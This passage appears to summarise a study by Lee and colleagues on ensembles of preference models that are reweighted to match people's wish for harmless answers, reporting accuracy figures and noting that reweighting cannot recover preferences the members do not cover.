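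Lee and colleagues used no disagreement loss. They varied the members through random starts and fixed random additions to their outputs, which was enough to capture some differences in preference but not others. When people wanted harmless answers, reweighting the members raised accuracy from 50.9 to 57.7 per cent, while a model trained specifically for harmlessness reached 73.3 per cent. Reweighting can't recover a preference the members don't cover, and it didn't help with severe changes in the inputs.
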